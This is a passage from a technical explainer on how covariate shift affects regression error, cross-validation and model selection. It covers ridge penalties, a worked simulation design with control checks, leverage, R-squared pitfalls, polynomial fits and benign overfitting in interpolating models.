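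Plain least squares with a correct linear model is a special case. It has no shrinkage, so the term that depends on the true coefficients disappears, and training and target error are both multiples of the noise variance. Target error is then proportional to training error on average, but the factor depends on the target covariance, so an analyst cannot determine it from the training data alone. In the 20-feature example, the factor is 2.8 without a shift and 4.2 when one feature's variance ratio is 25.

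Correlated training cases, such as successive observations in a time series, also make ordinary GCV inaccurate. Atanasov and colleagues correct for this with a modified factor, which requires knowing or estimating how the cases are correlated. This correction needs no information about a target distribution because new cases have the same feature covariance as the training cases.

### A wrong level and a wrong choice

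Cross-validation can underestimate the error of every candidate model and still rank the models correctly. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between models, but not for deciding whether a model is accurate enough to use. Bates and colleagues cite earlier work showing that comparing two models by cross-validation is, in a sense, statistically easier than estimating the error of either. But Xu and Tibshirani warn that cross-validation's bias under covariate shift may lead to poor model selection. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) also cautions that settings tuned on source data can be overfitted or overconfident on the target data.

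When the choice is whether to include a single independent feature, the shift usually doesn't change which model ranks better. Suppose the feature has a true coefficient $b$ and a variance of one in the source and $c$ in the target. Omitting it adds $b^2c$ to the target error, because the model misses that part of the signal. Including it adds about $\sigma^2c/(n-k-1)$, because the model has to estimate the coefficient. Both terms are proportional to $c$, so including the feature is better if $b^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2/(n-k-1)$, whatever the value of $c$. In the 20-feature example, this threshold is 1/29, or about 0.034.

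The argument is correct to first order, but it ignores an effect on the other coefficients. Omitting the feature leaves one fewer coefficient to estimate, but the feature's effect on the outcome then acts as extra noise. For independent Gaussian features, including these effects gives the exact average advantage of keeping feature $j$ in a model with $k$ features:

$$\left(b^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{n-k-1}\right)\left(c_j+\frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{i\neq j}c_i\right)$$

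The second bracket is always positive, so the variance ratios affect only the size of the advantage. If $b^2$ is 0.05, keeping the feature lowers average error by 0.025 without a shift and by 0.40 when its variance ratio is 25.

This result holds on average, but cross-validation can select the wrong model in a particular sample. A useless feature, meaning one with a true coefficient of zero, raises average source error by 0.056 and average target error by 0.88 at a ratio of 25. With normal noise, choosing between 19 and 20 features by GCV keeps a useless 20th feature in about one sample in six. In these samples, noise happened to give the feature a large coefficient, so the increase in target error will usually be well above the average. The shift does not make this mistake more frequent, but it greatly increases the error that results.

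### Features chosen as a bundle

The two losses may not grow in proportion when an analyst has to accept or reject several features at once, for example when a supplier sells a set of measurements as a package or when the choice is between two complete models.

Suppose there are 50 training cases, a noise variance of one and five independent Gaussian features, each with mean zero and variance one in the source data. One feature is useless, and the other four have squared coefficients of 0.05 each. The analyst can either fit all five by least squares or predict zero for every case. Fitting all five adds $5/(50-5-1)$, or 0.11, to the expected squared error because the coefficients must be estimated. Predicting zero adds $4\times0.05$, or 0.20, because it ignores the four useful features. Including noise, the expected squared error on source data is 1.11 for the five-feature fit and 1.20 for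 predicting zero. Ten-fold cross-validation gives the same ranking on average, with scores of 1.13 and 1.20.

If the useless feature has a variance ratio of 25 in the target, the sum of the variance ratios rises from 5 to 29, and the bundle's error rises to $1+29/44$, or 1.66. Predicting zero still gives an error of 1.20, because this feature contributes nothing to the outcome however widely it varies. The model with the lower error on held-out source data now has the higher error on the target, which is a selection reversal. The two models have equal error when $(4+c)/44 = 0.20$, where $c$ is the useless feature's variance ratio, so the reversal begins above $c = 4.8$.

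| Change in the target | Error of the bundle | Error of predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Useless feature has a ratio of 4.8 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Useless feature has a ratio of 25 | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| One useful feature has a ratio of 25 | 1.66 | 2.40 |
| All five features have a ratio of 25 | 3.84 | 6.00 |

The same increase in variance favours the bundle if it occurs in a useful feature. The bundle's error is again 1.66, but the model that predicts zero misses much more signal. If the variance of all five features rises by the same factor, both errors grow in proportion and the bundle still has the lower error. The ranking reverses only if the shift increases the bundle's estimation error by a larger factor than the signal it captures.

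An analyst who can choose features individually could keep the four useful ones and drop the fifth. That model's average error is 1.09 on the source and remains 1.09 when the useless feature's variance ratio is 25.

The figures in the table are averages over training samples. With normal noise and a ratio of 25 for the useless feature, the bundle still beats predicting zero in about a third of samples, because its estimated coefficient for that feature happens to be close to zero. The bundle's cross-validation score does not help identify these samples, by the independence result of Bates and colleagues.

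The choice of ridge penalty also affects many features at once, since a single number controls how strongly the method shrinks all the coefficients. When the features don't shift, GCV is a sound way to choose that number. *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices* (2026) bounds the extra prediction error from using the penalty with the lowest GCV score, under fairly weak conditions on the features.

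Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, identify a case in which the chosen penalty remains the best under any covariate shift. They assume that the true coefficients are random and uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variances. The best penalty is then the number of features per training case divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, which does not depend on the target covariance. GCV can therefore still find the best penalty, even though it misestimates the target error. If the coefficients and noise are normal, ridge regression with this penalty gives the best possible prediction for every individual case, so changing how often each kind of case occurs cannot make another penalty better. Similarly, if all five squared coefficients in the five-feature example were equal, the sum of the variance ratios would multiply both errors,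 and no shift could reverse their ranking.

Patil and colleagues note that such evenly spread signals are generally unrealistic. When some coefficients are much larger than others, the best penalty depends on the target. If the target varies most in the directions where the true coefficients are large, shrinkage removes more of the signal that matters there, so a smaller penalty is better. With more features than training cases and little noise, the best penalty for the target can be negative, which enlarges the coefficients, although the best penalty for the source is positive. In an experiment on MNIST images of handwritten digits, Patil and colleagues shifted the test distribution by leaving out some digits. The best penalty was 1.03 with every digit present, 0.48 without the fours, zero without the threes and fours, and −0.48 without the twos, threes and fours.

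## Building a simulation that shows the effect

A short program can show that target error rises as one feature's variance ratio increases, while the cross-validation score stays the same. Simulated data work well here because the analyst knows the true coefficients and can change one feature's variance while keeping everything else fixed. In real data, several features usually shift together, and the relation between features and outcome may shift too.

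### The procedure

The simulation uses the 20-feature example with 50 training cases. Nineteen features have a coefficient of 0.283, so each squared coefficient is 0.08. The eleventh feature is useless, and only its variance changes in the target distribution.

In each repetition, the program fits 20 least-squares models. The smallest uses only feature 1, and each larger model adds the next feature on the list. Any model that includes one of the last nine useful features therefore also includes feature 11, which is useless.

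```
b = 20 coefficients: 0.283 each, except b[11] = 0
ratios = 1, 4, 25, 100
set the random seed once

repeat 1,000 times:
    X = 50 x 20 standard normal draws
    y = X b + 50 standard normal noises
    Z = 10,000 x 20 standard normal draws
    e = 10,000 standard normal noises
    for m = 1 to 20:
        fit y on the first m columns of X
        record training error and ten-fold CV score
        for each ratio c:
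            T = Z with column 11 multiplied by sqrt(c)
            outcome = T b + e
            record mean squared error on (T, outcome)
    for each ratio c:
        record the size with the lowest CV score
        record the size with the lowest test error

report means, standard deviations and how often the two sizes match
```

At a ratio of 1, the test cases come from the source distribution, so their average error estimates source error. The program widens the feature before computing the test outcomes, so the relation between features and outcome stays the same at every ratio.

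All four test samples use the same draws, a technique called common random numbers, and differ only in the multiplier for column 11. Because the samples share their noise, much of the chance variation cancels when the analyst compares two ratios. For the same reason, all 20 models should use the same cross-validation folds. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) uses common random numbers to compare variants of a statistical method, and with 20,000 replications it estimates the differences with standard errors of 0.003 to 0.005.

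*High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares* (2026) simulates covariate shift with a single parameter that changes the features' means, variances and covariances together. This is reasonable for testing a method meant for general shifts, but it can't show how much of a rise in error came from one feature's variance. The design includes a setting of zero, where the source and target distributions are identical, which serves the same purpose as a ratio of 1 here.

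*How to check a simulation study* (White, Pham and colleagues, 2023) recommends generating one very large data set and inspecting it before running the loop, and uses 100,000 cases in its own example. In this simulation, the eleventh feature of a target sample at ratio 25 should have a variance close to 25, the other features should have variances close to one, and no two features should be noticeably correlated. A regression on all 20 features should recover the coefficients almost exactly.

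This check catches the common mistake of confusing variances with standard deviations. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* notes that the usual notation for a normal distribution gives its variance, while Stata's random-number function takes a standard deviation. An analyst who passes a variance of 25 to such a function gets a variance ratio of 625 instead of 25, and the full model's average error rises to 23.2 instead of 2.52.

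### The results to expect

White and colleagues also advise including settings where the answer is already known. Every average in this simulation has a known value because the features are Gaussian and the features a model omits act as extra noise. The table gives the averages for five of the 20 models.

| Features in model | Training error | Ten-fold CV score | Source error | Target error, ratio 25 |
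|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 2.23 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| 11 | 1.34 | 2.29 | 2.22 | 3.30 |
| 15 | 0.98 | 2.12 | 2.02 | 3.01 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 1.83 | 1.69 | 2.52 |

The full model has the lowest average source error and cross-validation score, but the ten-feature model has a lower average error on the target because it leaves out the useless feature. This selection reversal begins at a ratio of about 14.7. At a ratio of 25, the full model is hardly more accurate than predicting zero for every case, and both have an average error of 2.52 to two decimal places.

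The program also counts how often cross-validation picks the size with the lowest target error. Cross-validation will often miss that size even without a shift, because the average source errors of the 19-feature and 20-feature models differ by only 0.07. The match rate at a ratio of 1 is therefore the baseline for the rates at higher ratios.

A match rate does not measure how much a wrong choice raises the target error. At a ratio of 25, the full model has a lower target error than the ten-feature model in about half of all training samples, because its coefficient for the useless feature is close to zero in those samples. Its average error is still 0.36 higher, because the coefficient is far from zero in some of the others. At a ratio of 100, the full model has the lower error in fewer than a third of samples, and its average error is 2.94 higher. The report should therefore also give the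 average difference in target error between the model that cross-validation picked and the best model.

The full model's error also varies more across training samples as the ratio grows. Its standard deviation is 0.29 without a shift, 1.35 at a ratio of 25 and 5.18 at a ratio of 100. The larger this spread, the more repetitions the simulation needs. *Performance Measures*, a chapter on analysing simulations, defines the Monte Carlo standard error as the standard error of a performance estimate that comes from using a finite number of repetitions. For an average, it is the standard deviation across repetitions divided by the square root of their number. With 1,000 repetitions, the average error at a ratio of 25 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is small compared with the rise from 1.69 to 2.52. With 100 repetitions, it would be 0.13.

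The standard error of a match rate $p$ over $R$ repetitions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/R}$. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models*, a protocol for a larger simulation study, uses this formula to justify 2,000 repetitions, which keep the standard error to at most about one percentage point, with the maximum at $p=0.5$. With 1,000 repetitions, the maximum is 1.6 points.

### Three controls

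A rise in error from 1.69 to 2.52 matches the theory, but a bug could also cause it. Three more runs at a ratio of 25 can show that the rise comes from estimation error.

Predicting with the true coefficients provides a control for the simulation. The average error should be 1.00 at every ratio, since only the noise remains. If the error rises with the ratio, the program has changed the noise or the relation between features and outcome along with the features. These predictions should use the same preprocessing code as the fitted models, so that the control also detects faults in that code.

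Refitting the model on 50 shifted cases should return average error on the target to 1.69. This would rule out the possibility that a widely varying feature makes outcomes harder to predict for any model trained on 50 cases. When the feature varies as much in the training data as in the target, the model estimates the eleventh coefficient more precisely, by exactly enough to offset the feature's larger spread.

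A stricter version of this control reuses the original training draws. The program multiplies column 11 of the training features by five, recomputes the outcomes with the same noise and refits. On the widened test cases, the new model makes the same errors as the original model made on the unwidened ones, so any difference beyond rounding points to a mistake in the code.

Drawing more training cases from the source should shrink the difference between target and source error from 0.83 with 50 cases to 0.30 with 100, 0.13 with 200 and 0.02 with 1,000. Error from misspecification or concept shift would remain however many cases the program drew.

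*The Truth about Linear Regression* (Shalizi, 2025) gives an example that would fail this last control. The outcome is the square root of a single feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the model is a straight line. When the feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best possible line has an intercept of 0.27 and a slope of 0.8. At a feature value of 2.5, this line gives 2.27, but the square root is 1.58. The error of 0.69 is nearly 14 times the noise's standard deviation, and even unlimited training cases between 0 and 1 would not reduce it.

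### Rohlfs's simulation

Rohlfs's 45-feature simulation also fits increasingly large models to small samples, but it tests them on new cases from the same population. The predictors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 45, 44 and so on down to one. They all have the same coefficient, so the predictors that vary most also account for the most variance in the outcome. The outcome has a variance of one, of which noise accounts for about 0.42.

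In each of 1,000 runs, Rohlfs adds predictors in order of decreasing variance and scores every regression on 10,000 test cases. The main design uses 80 training cases, and other versions use 50 to 1,000. The table shows results for constant-variance noise, averaged over all runs and all 45 model sizes.

| Training cases | Training error | Test error | Test cases with leverage above 1 | Test error on those cases |
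|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.326 | 1.511 | 46.6% | 2.218 |
| 80 | 0.414 | 0.802 | 14.6% | 0.992 |
| 100 | 0.447 | 0.728 | 2.7% | 0.911 |
| 125 | 0.467 | 0.681 | 0.1% | 0.883 |
| 1,000 | 0.547 | 0.570 | none | |

No training case has leverage above one. With 80 training cases, the leave-one-out score of 0.804 almost exactly matches the average error over the whole test sample, but it is too low for the one in seven test cases with leverage above one, which have an average error of 0.992.

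The averages combine models of different sizes, so they compare high-leverage cases with the rest less directly than it seems. For a model with $k$ features and $n$ training cases, a fresh case's leverage averages about $k/(n-k-1)$, so it tends to exceed one only when $k$ is more than half of $n$. High-leverage cases therefore come mostly from large models, which omit few useful predictors.

In another version of the simulation, with 950 predictors and 1,250 training cases, the comparison reverses, and the average error is lower on cases with leverage above one (0.348) than overall (0.493). The smaller models raise the overall average because they leave out hundreds of useful predictors, but they never produce such high leverage. A cleaner test of leverage would compare high- and low-leverage cases within a single model.

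Rohlfs's abstract refers to test samples "that differ substantially from the training set", but in the simulation these are groups of cases with similar leverage, all from the same population. The results therefore show that a model can do badly on unusual cases while its average held-out score is accurate, but they do not measure the effect of a population shift.

The design would test population shift if the program multiplied one predictor's standard deviation by five in the test sample only. With constant noise variance and 80 training cases, this change would raise the average test error of the model with all 45 predictors from 1.00 to 1.30. The rise would be the same whether the predictor's original standard deviation was 45 or 1, because it depends only on the ratio of the predictor's test variance to its training variance.

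Some of the figures in the 2022 preprint appear to be wrong. Rohlfs also ran the simulation with heteroskedastic noise, whose variance differs from case to case. For the 45-predictor models with 80 or more training cases, the preprint gives the same test errors for both kinds of noise, to three decimal places, even though the training errors differ. With 1,000 training cases, test error is 1.04 times the training error for constant noise and 1.18 times for heteroskedastic noise. In the 950-predictor version with 5,000 training cases, where the test errors do differ, the ratio is 1.12 for both. The constant-noise test errors were most likely copied into the heteroskedastic rows. For 1,000 training cases, a heteroskedastic test error of around 0.50 would be more plausible than the printed 0.570. The constant-noise results do not have this problem, but the heteroskedastic results are worth checking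 before use, either against the version that Rohlfs published in *The American Statistician* in 2023 or by rerunning the code.

### Brain scans

Rohlfs applied the same method to real data on 283 people from Ithaca and Toronto. The regressions used features from MRI brain scans to predict scores on a psychological test of executive function, which covers memory, mental flexibility and self-regulation. Rohlfs reduced each scan to 16,384 brightness values and then to 50 principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of those values that capture as much of their variation as possible. In each of 1,000 random splits, Rohlfs fitted regressions on the first component, the first two, and so on up to all 50.

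| Share of people used for training | Training error | Test error | Test cases with leverage above 1 | Test error on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.219 | 0.902 | 30.4% | 1.895 |
| 50% | 0.284 | 0.466 | 4.6% | 1.290 |
| 75% | 0.306 | 0.414 | 1.3% | 1.409 |

The test score has a variance of 0.47, so predicting the average score for everyone would give an error of about 0.47. When trained on a quarter of the people, the regressions had about twice that error on average. When trained on three quarters, they did slightly better than predicting the average, but on the few cases with leverage above one, their error was still about three times that of predicting the average.

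These cases have little influence on a held-out score. In the 75 per cent split, they make up 1.3 per cent of test cases and contribute about 0.02 of the average error of 0.414. PRESS gives 0.415, but Rohlfs notes that it is artificially close to the test error here because the same people appear in the training set in some splits and in the test set in others. A clinic whose patients mostly had scans like the high-leverage ones could see errors well above 0.414.

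The brain scans provide weaker evidence about the cause than the simulation does. Nobody knows the true relation between the scans and the test score, so the first of the three controls is impossible. Some of the large errors may be misspecification error, caused by a straight-line model failing on unusual brains. As in the simulation, the averages also combine models of different sizes.

### When R-squared rises with the error

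Analysts often report R-squared, the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains, instead of the mean squared error. On a test sample, R-squared equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the outcome's variance. Widening the spread of a feature that affects the outcome also increases the outcome's variance, so R-squared can rise even as predictions get worse.

In the table, the full 20-feature model again has 50 training cases, but only one feature affects the outcome, with a coefficient of 1. The errors are the same whether the program widens this feature or a useless one.

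| Variance ratio | Squared error | R-squared, useful feature widened | R-squared, useless feature widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 2.52 | 0.90 | −0.26 |
| 100 | 5.10 | 0.95 | −1.55 |

At a ratio of 25, widening the useful feature raises R-squared from 0.16 to 0.90 while the squared error grows by half. The typical prediction is further from the truth, but R-squared rises because the outcome's variance grows much more than the squared error. Widening a useless feature instead leaves the outcome's variance unchanged, so R-squared falls as the error rises.

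Shalizi shows that this happens even to a model with the exact true coefficient $a$. Its R-squared is

$$R^2=\frac{a^2\operatorname{Var}(X)}{a^2\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

which approaches one as the feature's variance grows and zero as it shrinks. The model's accuracy is the same throughout. In Shalizi's square-root example, lines fitted to three samples with different feature distributions have R-squared values of 0.92, 0.70 and 0.77. A single line through all three samples has the highest value, 0.96, although it is not a good approximation to the curve in any one place.

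R-squared is still useful for measuring how much better the model does than predicting the target's average for every case. But to judge the effect of a shift, the simulation should report squared error, or excess error as a multiple of the noise variance.

### Errors in the shift itself

Many programs standardise features before fitting, by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The program should standardise the test features with the training sample's means and standard deviations. If it uses the test sample's statistics instead, it divides the widened feature by five, which removes the shift from the model's input. For a useless feature at a ratio of 25, the effect then disappears and average error returns to 1.69.

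For a useful feature, the same mistake makes the error far too large, because the outcome still responds to the feature's full variation while the model receives values only a fifth as large. This adds 16 times the squared coefficient to the error. With a coefficient of 1, the average error is 17.69, 16 of which comes from the faulty preprocessing.

Widening a feature after computing the outcomes has a similar result. The outcomes then depend on the original values, while the model receives values five times as large. This adds 16 times the squared coefficient to the expected squared error of predictions from the true coefficients. In the main simulation, the widened feature has a coefficient of zero, so the mistake does not affect the outcomes and the first control would not reveal it. Running the program once with a useful feature widened is a way to check for it.

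Adding noise to a feature to increase its variance can also change the relation. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) simulate an outcome with two causes, only one of which is available to the model. A third variable depends on both causes, so it carries information about the unobserved one. They perturb one variable at a time, and in one series they add independent noise to this third variable.

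The added noise increases the variable's variance, but it also makes the variable less informative about the hidden cause. A model that learned the relation perfectly from unlimited unperturbed data has an error of 1.5 before any perturbation and 5.5 at the strongest one, where the added noise has a standard deviation of 4. This model has no estimation error, so the whole rise is due to the changed relation, even though the third variable's variance ratio is only 6.3. Zuo and Wang chose this shift deliberately, to study when such a variable stops being useful, but using it to simulate pure covariate shift would be a mistake because it changes the relation.

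An omitted variable can change the relation between the features and the outcome without visibly changing the features. Shalizi generates an outcome by adding two variables and a little noise, then fits a regression on only one of them. When the correlation between the two variables changes from 0.1 to −0.1, each variable's own distribution stays the same, but the best slope for the included variable falls from 1.1 to 0.9. With the old slope, the model's expected squared error rises from 1.00 to 1.04. For a model that uses only the included variable, this is a concept shift, and checking that variable's variance would not reveal it.

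### Random numbers

A simulation with a single training sample can give a misleading result. At a ratio of 25, for example, the full model's target error is below the average source error of 1.69 in roughly one sample in four. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* lists too few repetitions and unreported Monte Carlo uncertainty among the common failings of published simulations.

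More repetitions do not help if they are copies of one another. White and colleagues warn that a program that resets the random-number state at the end of each repetition will produce identical data from the second repetition onwards. The standard deviation across repetitions and the Monte Carlo standard error would then be close to zero, making the results seem more precise than they are. They suggest running three repetitions first and checking that the second and third give different data.

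The program must also draw new training data in each repetition. White and colleagues describe a meta-analysis simulation that drew the random effects once and reused them, so its results left out the variation between draws. Similarly, if this simulation drew one training sample and 1,000 test samples, it would measure the error of one model very precisely but miss how the error varies between training samples. White and colleagues also recommend storing the random-number state at the start of each repetition, which lets the analyst recreate any sample with an extreme error and check whether the eleventh coefficient caused it.

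## Curved models and models that fit the training data exactly

Analysts often add the square and cube of a feature to a model so that it can fit a curve. When the feature varies more in the target data than in the training data, its square and cube increase in spread even more, so errors in their coefficients add far more prediction error than an error in a slope does.

### A cubic fitted to a straight-line relation

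Suppose a feature $x$ is standard normal in the source, the outcome is a linear function of $x$ plus noise with variance one, and an analyst fits a cubic polynomial to 200 cases. The cubic can represent the true relation by setting the coefficients for $x^2$ and $x^3$ to zero, so all of its excess error is estimation error.

The calculation is easier if the cubic is written as an intercept plus a weighted sum of the Hermite terms $x$, $(x^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and $(x^3-3x)/\sqrt6$. Any cubic can be written this way, so the fitted curve doesn't change. In the source, each term has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with the others. In a large sample, each of the four coefficients has an error variance of about $1/n$ and adds about $1/n$ to the excess error, for a total of about 4/200, or 0.02.

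If the feature's standard deviation triples in the target, each term's contribution grows by its mean square there:

$$\mathbb{E}[x^2]=9,\qquad \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x^2-1)^2\bigr]=113,\qquad \tfrac16\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x^3-3x)^2\bigr]=1593$$

| Highest power in the model | Growth of that term's error | Source excess error | Target excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 113 | 0.015 | 0.62 |
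| 3 | 1,593 | 0.020 | 8.58 |

The quadratic term grows by more than $9^2=81$ because the average of $x^2$ also rises from 1 to 9, which adds another 32. The cubic term grows by more than $9^3=729$ because $x^3$ is correlated with $x$. In the source, $3x$ explains part of $x^3$, so only 40 per cent of the variance of $x^3$ helps to determine the cubic coefficient. In the target, $3x$ explains much less of $x^3$, so an error in that coefficient acts on 87 per cent of the variance.

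Nearly all the error from overfitting occurs at input values that almost never appear in the source. At $x=6$, two standard deviations from the target mean, the cubic's typical error is six times the noise's standard deviation. Fewer than one source case in a hundred million lies that far out. On held-out source data, the cubic's expected error is 1.02, barely above the straight line's 1.01.

More source data would still fix the problem, but slowly. The analyst would need about 86,000 cases to bring the target excess error down to 0.02, and slightly more in practice because the leading-order figures are lower bounds on the average error.

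### A straight line fitted to a curve

A model that is too simple can fail just as badly for a different reason. Suppose the true relation is $x+0.1(x^2-1)$, which bends slightly, and the analyst fits a straight line. The best line on the source is $x$, which omits the term $0.1(x^2-1)$. The mean square of that term is 0.02 in the source and $0.01\times226=2.26$ in the target.

The table compares this line with a cubic, which can express the curve, at several sample sizes.

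| Source cases | Line, source | Cubic, source | Line, target | Cubic, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 2.31 | 8.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 2.27 | 1.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 2.26 | 0.09 |

As the sample grows, the line's target error hardly changes, because almost all of it is misspecification error, while the cubic's target error falls in proportion to the sample size. A selection reversal occurs between roughly 100 and 750 cases, where the cubic has the lower average error on held-out source data but the line has the lower error on the target. At 200 cases a quadratic would beat both, with a target excess error of 0.62, but to choose it the analyst would have to know that the relation has no cubic part.

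These two examples also show that choosing a simpler model doesn't reliably help when inputs change. The extra terms caused the failure when the true relationship was a straight line, but leaving out the quadratic term caused it when the relationship was slightly curved.

### Fitting every training outcome

The cubic has four coefficients for 200 cases. Many modern models have more coefficients than cases and can reproduce every training outcome exactly, noise included. In linear regression with more features than cases, infinitely many sets of coefficients do this. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients:

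$$\hat\beta = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}Y$$

Such a model can still predict well. Benign overfitting means fitting noisy outcomes exactly while keeping source error low. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) defines it as an asymptotic property of a sequence of learning problems, in which the probability that the model interpolates tends to one and its excess error on the source tends to zero.

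Suppose the source has $k$ strong directions, where variance is high, and a very large number of weak directions, where it is low. Here $k$ counts only the strong directions, not all the features. The model learns the main pattern from the strong directions and uses the weak ones to fit the noise. With enough weak directions, any two cases are nearly perpendicular in them, so the model can adjust its prediction for one training case while hardly changing its other predictions.

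A short calculation gives the cost of absorbing noise in this way. Let $\lambda_i$ be the source variance of weak direction $i$, and let $T$ be the sum of these variances. The noise of one training case enters a new case's prediction multiplied by about $w\cdot w'/T$, where $w$ and $w'$ are the weak parts of the two cases. The mean square of $w\cdot w'$ is $\sum\lambda_i^2$, so $n$ training cases together add $n\sum\lambda_i^2/T^2$ times the noise variance. This equals $n/R$, where

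$$R=\frac{\bigl(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

$R$ is an effective number of weak directions. If they all have the same variance, it is their actual number, and if a few dominate, it is much smaller. The strong directions behave as in ordinary regression and contribute about $k/n$. Mallinar and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form and extend them to a shifted target. If the shift multiplies the variance of every strong direction by $a$ and of every weak direction by $b$, the estimation error in units of the noise variance is

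$$\text{source: } \frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R}\qquad\qquad \text{target: } a\,\frac{k}{n}+b\,\frac{n}{R}$$

The factors $a$ and $b$ are variance ratios, and the term $a\,k/n$ is the sum of the strong directions' ratios divided by $n$, as in the linear formula for fewer features than cases. The approximations hold only up to constant factors, so they predict whether error rises or falls better than they predict its size. They also assume that source and target have the same principal directions and that the weak directions effectively outnumber the training cases.

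A change in a single direction affects the two terms very differently. With 60 training cases, 10 strong directions and 990 equally weak ones, a variance ratio of 25 in one strong direction raises the error by 24/60, or 0.40 times the noise variance. The same ratio in one weak direction raises it by about 0.0015 times the noise variance. "Strong" here means having high variance in the source, regardless of any effect on the outcome.

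### Which shifts help and which hurt

Subtracting the source error from the target error gives

$$(a-1)\,\frac{k}{n}+(b-1)\,\frac{n}{R}$$

A shift is beneficial if at least one ratio is below one and neither is above it, and malignant if at least one is above one and neither is below it. When one ratio is above one and the other is below it, the outcome depends on which term is larger. Mallinar and colleagues call a model mildly overparameterized if $n/R$ is much greater than $k/n$ times $|(a-1)/(1-b)|$, and severely overparameterized if it is much smaller.

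| Strong directions | Weak directions | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary more | Vary less | Error falls | Error rises |
| Vary less | Vary more | Error rises | Error falls |

Because the definition includes $a$ and $b$, the same fitted model can be mildly overparameterized for one shift and severely so for another.

In their main simulation, Mallinar and colleagues used 60 training cases and 10 strong directions with variance one. All other directions had a variance of one millionth. The target had twice the variance in the strong directions and a tenth of the variance in the weak ones. They then varied the total number of features. With 200 features, the approximations give an error of 0.48 on the source and 0.36 on the target, so the shift reduces error. With 1,000 features, they give 0.23 and 0.34, so the shift increases it. The predicted crossover is at roughly 330 features. Averaged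 over 100 runs, the simulation also showed the shift changing from beneficial to malignant as features were added.

It also showed a second crossover, where there are fewer features than cases and the model is an ordinary regression. The linear formula gives the exact location of this crossover. The variance ratios add up to 20 for the strong directions plus 0.1 for each weak one, and this total exceeds the number of features until that number reaches 22. The shift therefore hurts a regression with up to 21 features and helps one with 22 or more. Error on the source peaks when the numbers of features and cases are about equal, which is also where weak directions have the most influence.

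A change in the features' total variance doesn't reliably predict whether the error will rise or fall. Another simulation used 500 cases, 70 strong directions and 4,830 weak ones. One shift raised total variance from 94.2 to 94.4 but lowered the error, because variance rose in the strong directions and fell in the weak ones. The reverse shift lowered total variance to 93.9 and raised the error. Mallinar and colleagues report that bias, the error that would remain without noise, was below $10^{-16}$ in this simulation. That figure can't be right, because 500 cases cannot determine 4,900 coefficients. The lost signal should add about 0.004 to the error, which is still small compared with an estimation error of about 0.24 at a noise variance of one.

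### Neural networks and images

Mallinar and colleagues also trained neural networks with three hidden layers of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. The networks fitted 200 noisy training outcomes almost exactly. With 2,000 input features, beneficial and malignant shifts had the effects the linear theory predicts. With 20 input features, both shifts raised error, although the shift predicted to be beneficial raised it less. Widening the hidden layers from 512 to 2,048 units did not change the results qualitatively.

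The ratio of input features to training cases therefore mattered more than the number of parameters. This limits how far the theory applies, because many large networks have far more training cases than input features.

The image experiments, in which blurring lowered error and noise raised it, used a linear interpolator to tell dogs from trucks in CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 pixel values. Blurring removes variance, while random pixel noise adds it in every direction, so the variance ratio becomes very large in directions where the source images hardly vary. With 2,000 training images and correct labels, the excess classification error was 0.30 on blurred images and 0.47 on noisy ones. With 500 training images, it was 0.25 and 0.31, respectively.

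Fewer training images gave better results on both because 2,000 is closer to 3,072, where an interpolator's error peaks. Collecting more data could therefore make this kind of model worse, at least until the training examples clearly outnumbered the features.

When Mallinar and colleagues applied blur and noise together, the strong directions lost variance and the weak ones gained it. This combination helped when overparameterization was severe and hurt when it was mild, which matches the table. They call 500 images the mild case and 2,000 the severe one, but this looks like a slip, since by their own definition fewer images make overparameterization more severe.

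They then trained ResNet18, a standard image network with about 11.7 million parameters, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with some labels flipped at random. It fitted the flipped labels too. Both blur and noise now raised the error, though blur raised it less. This matches the result for networks with few input features, even though ResNet18 had more than 200 parameters per image.

### Does a larger model cope better?

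Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, argue that larger models are more robust to shifts in the inputs. They study random feature regression, which passes the inputs through a layer of units with fixed random weights and fits a regression to the units' outputs. Adding units makes the model larger without changing the data. They derive exact formulas for the error by letting the numbers of cases, inputs and units grow together in fixed proportions.

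In their terms, a shift is harder if it moves the target's variance away from directions where the source varies a lot and towards those where it varies little. If the model has no ridge penalty and its units outnumber the training cases, adding units never increases the target error or widens the gap in error between a harder and an easier shift.

They also prove that, among such models of different sizes, target error is a linear function of source error, with a slope of at least one for hard shifts and at most one for easy ones. Within this family, the model with the lowest source error therefore also has the lowest target error. The held-out score can still be far from the target error, because the slope and intercept depend on the shift.

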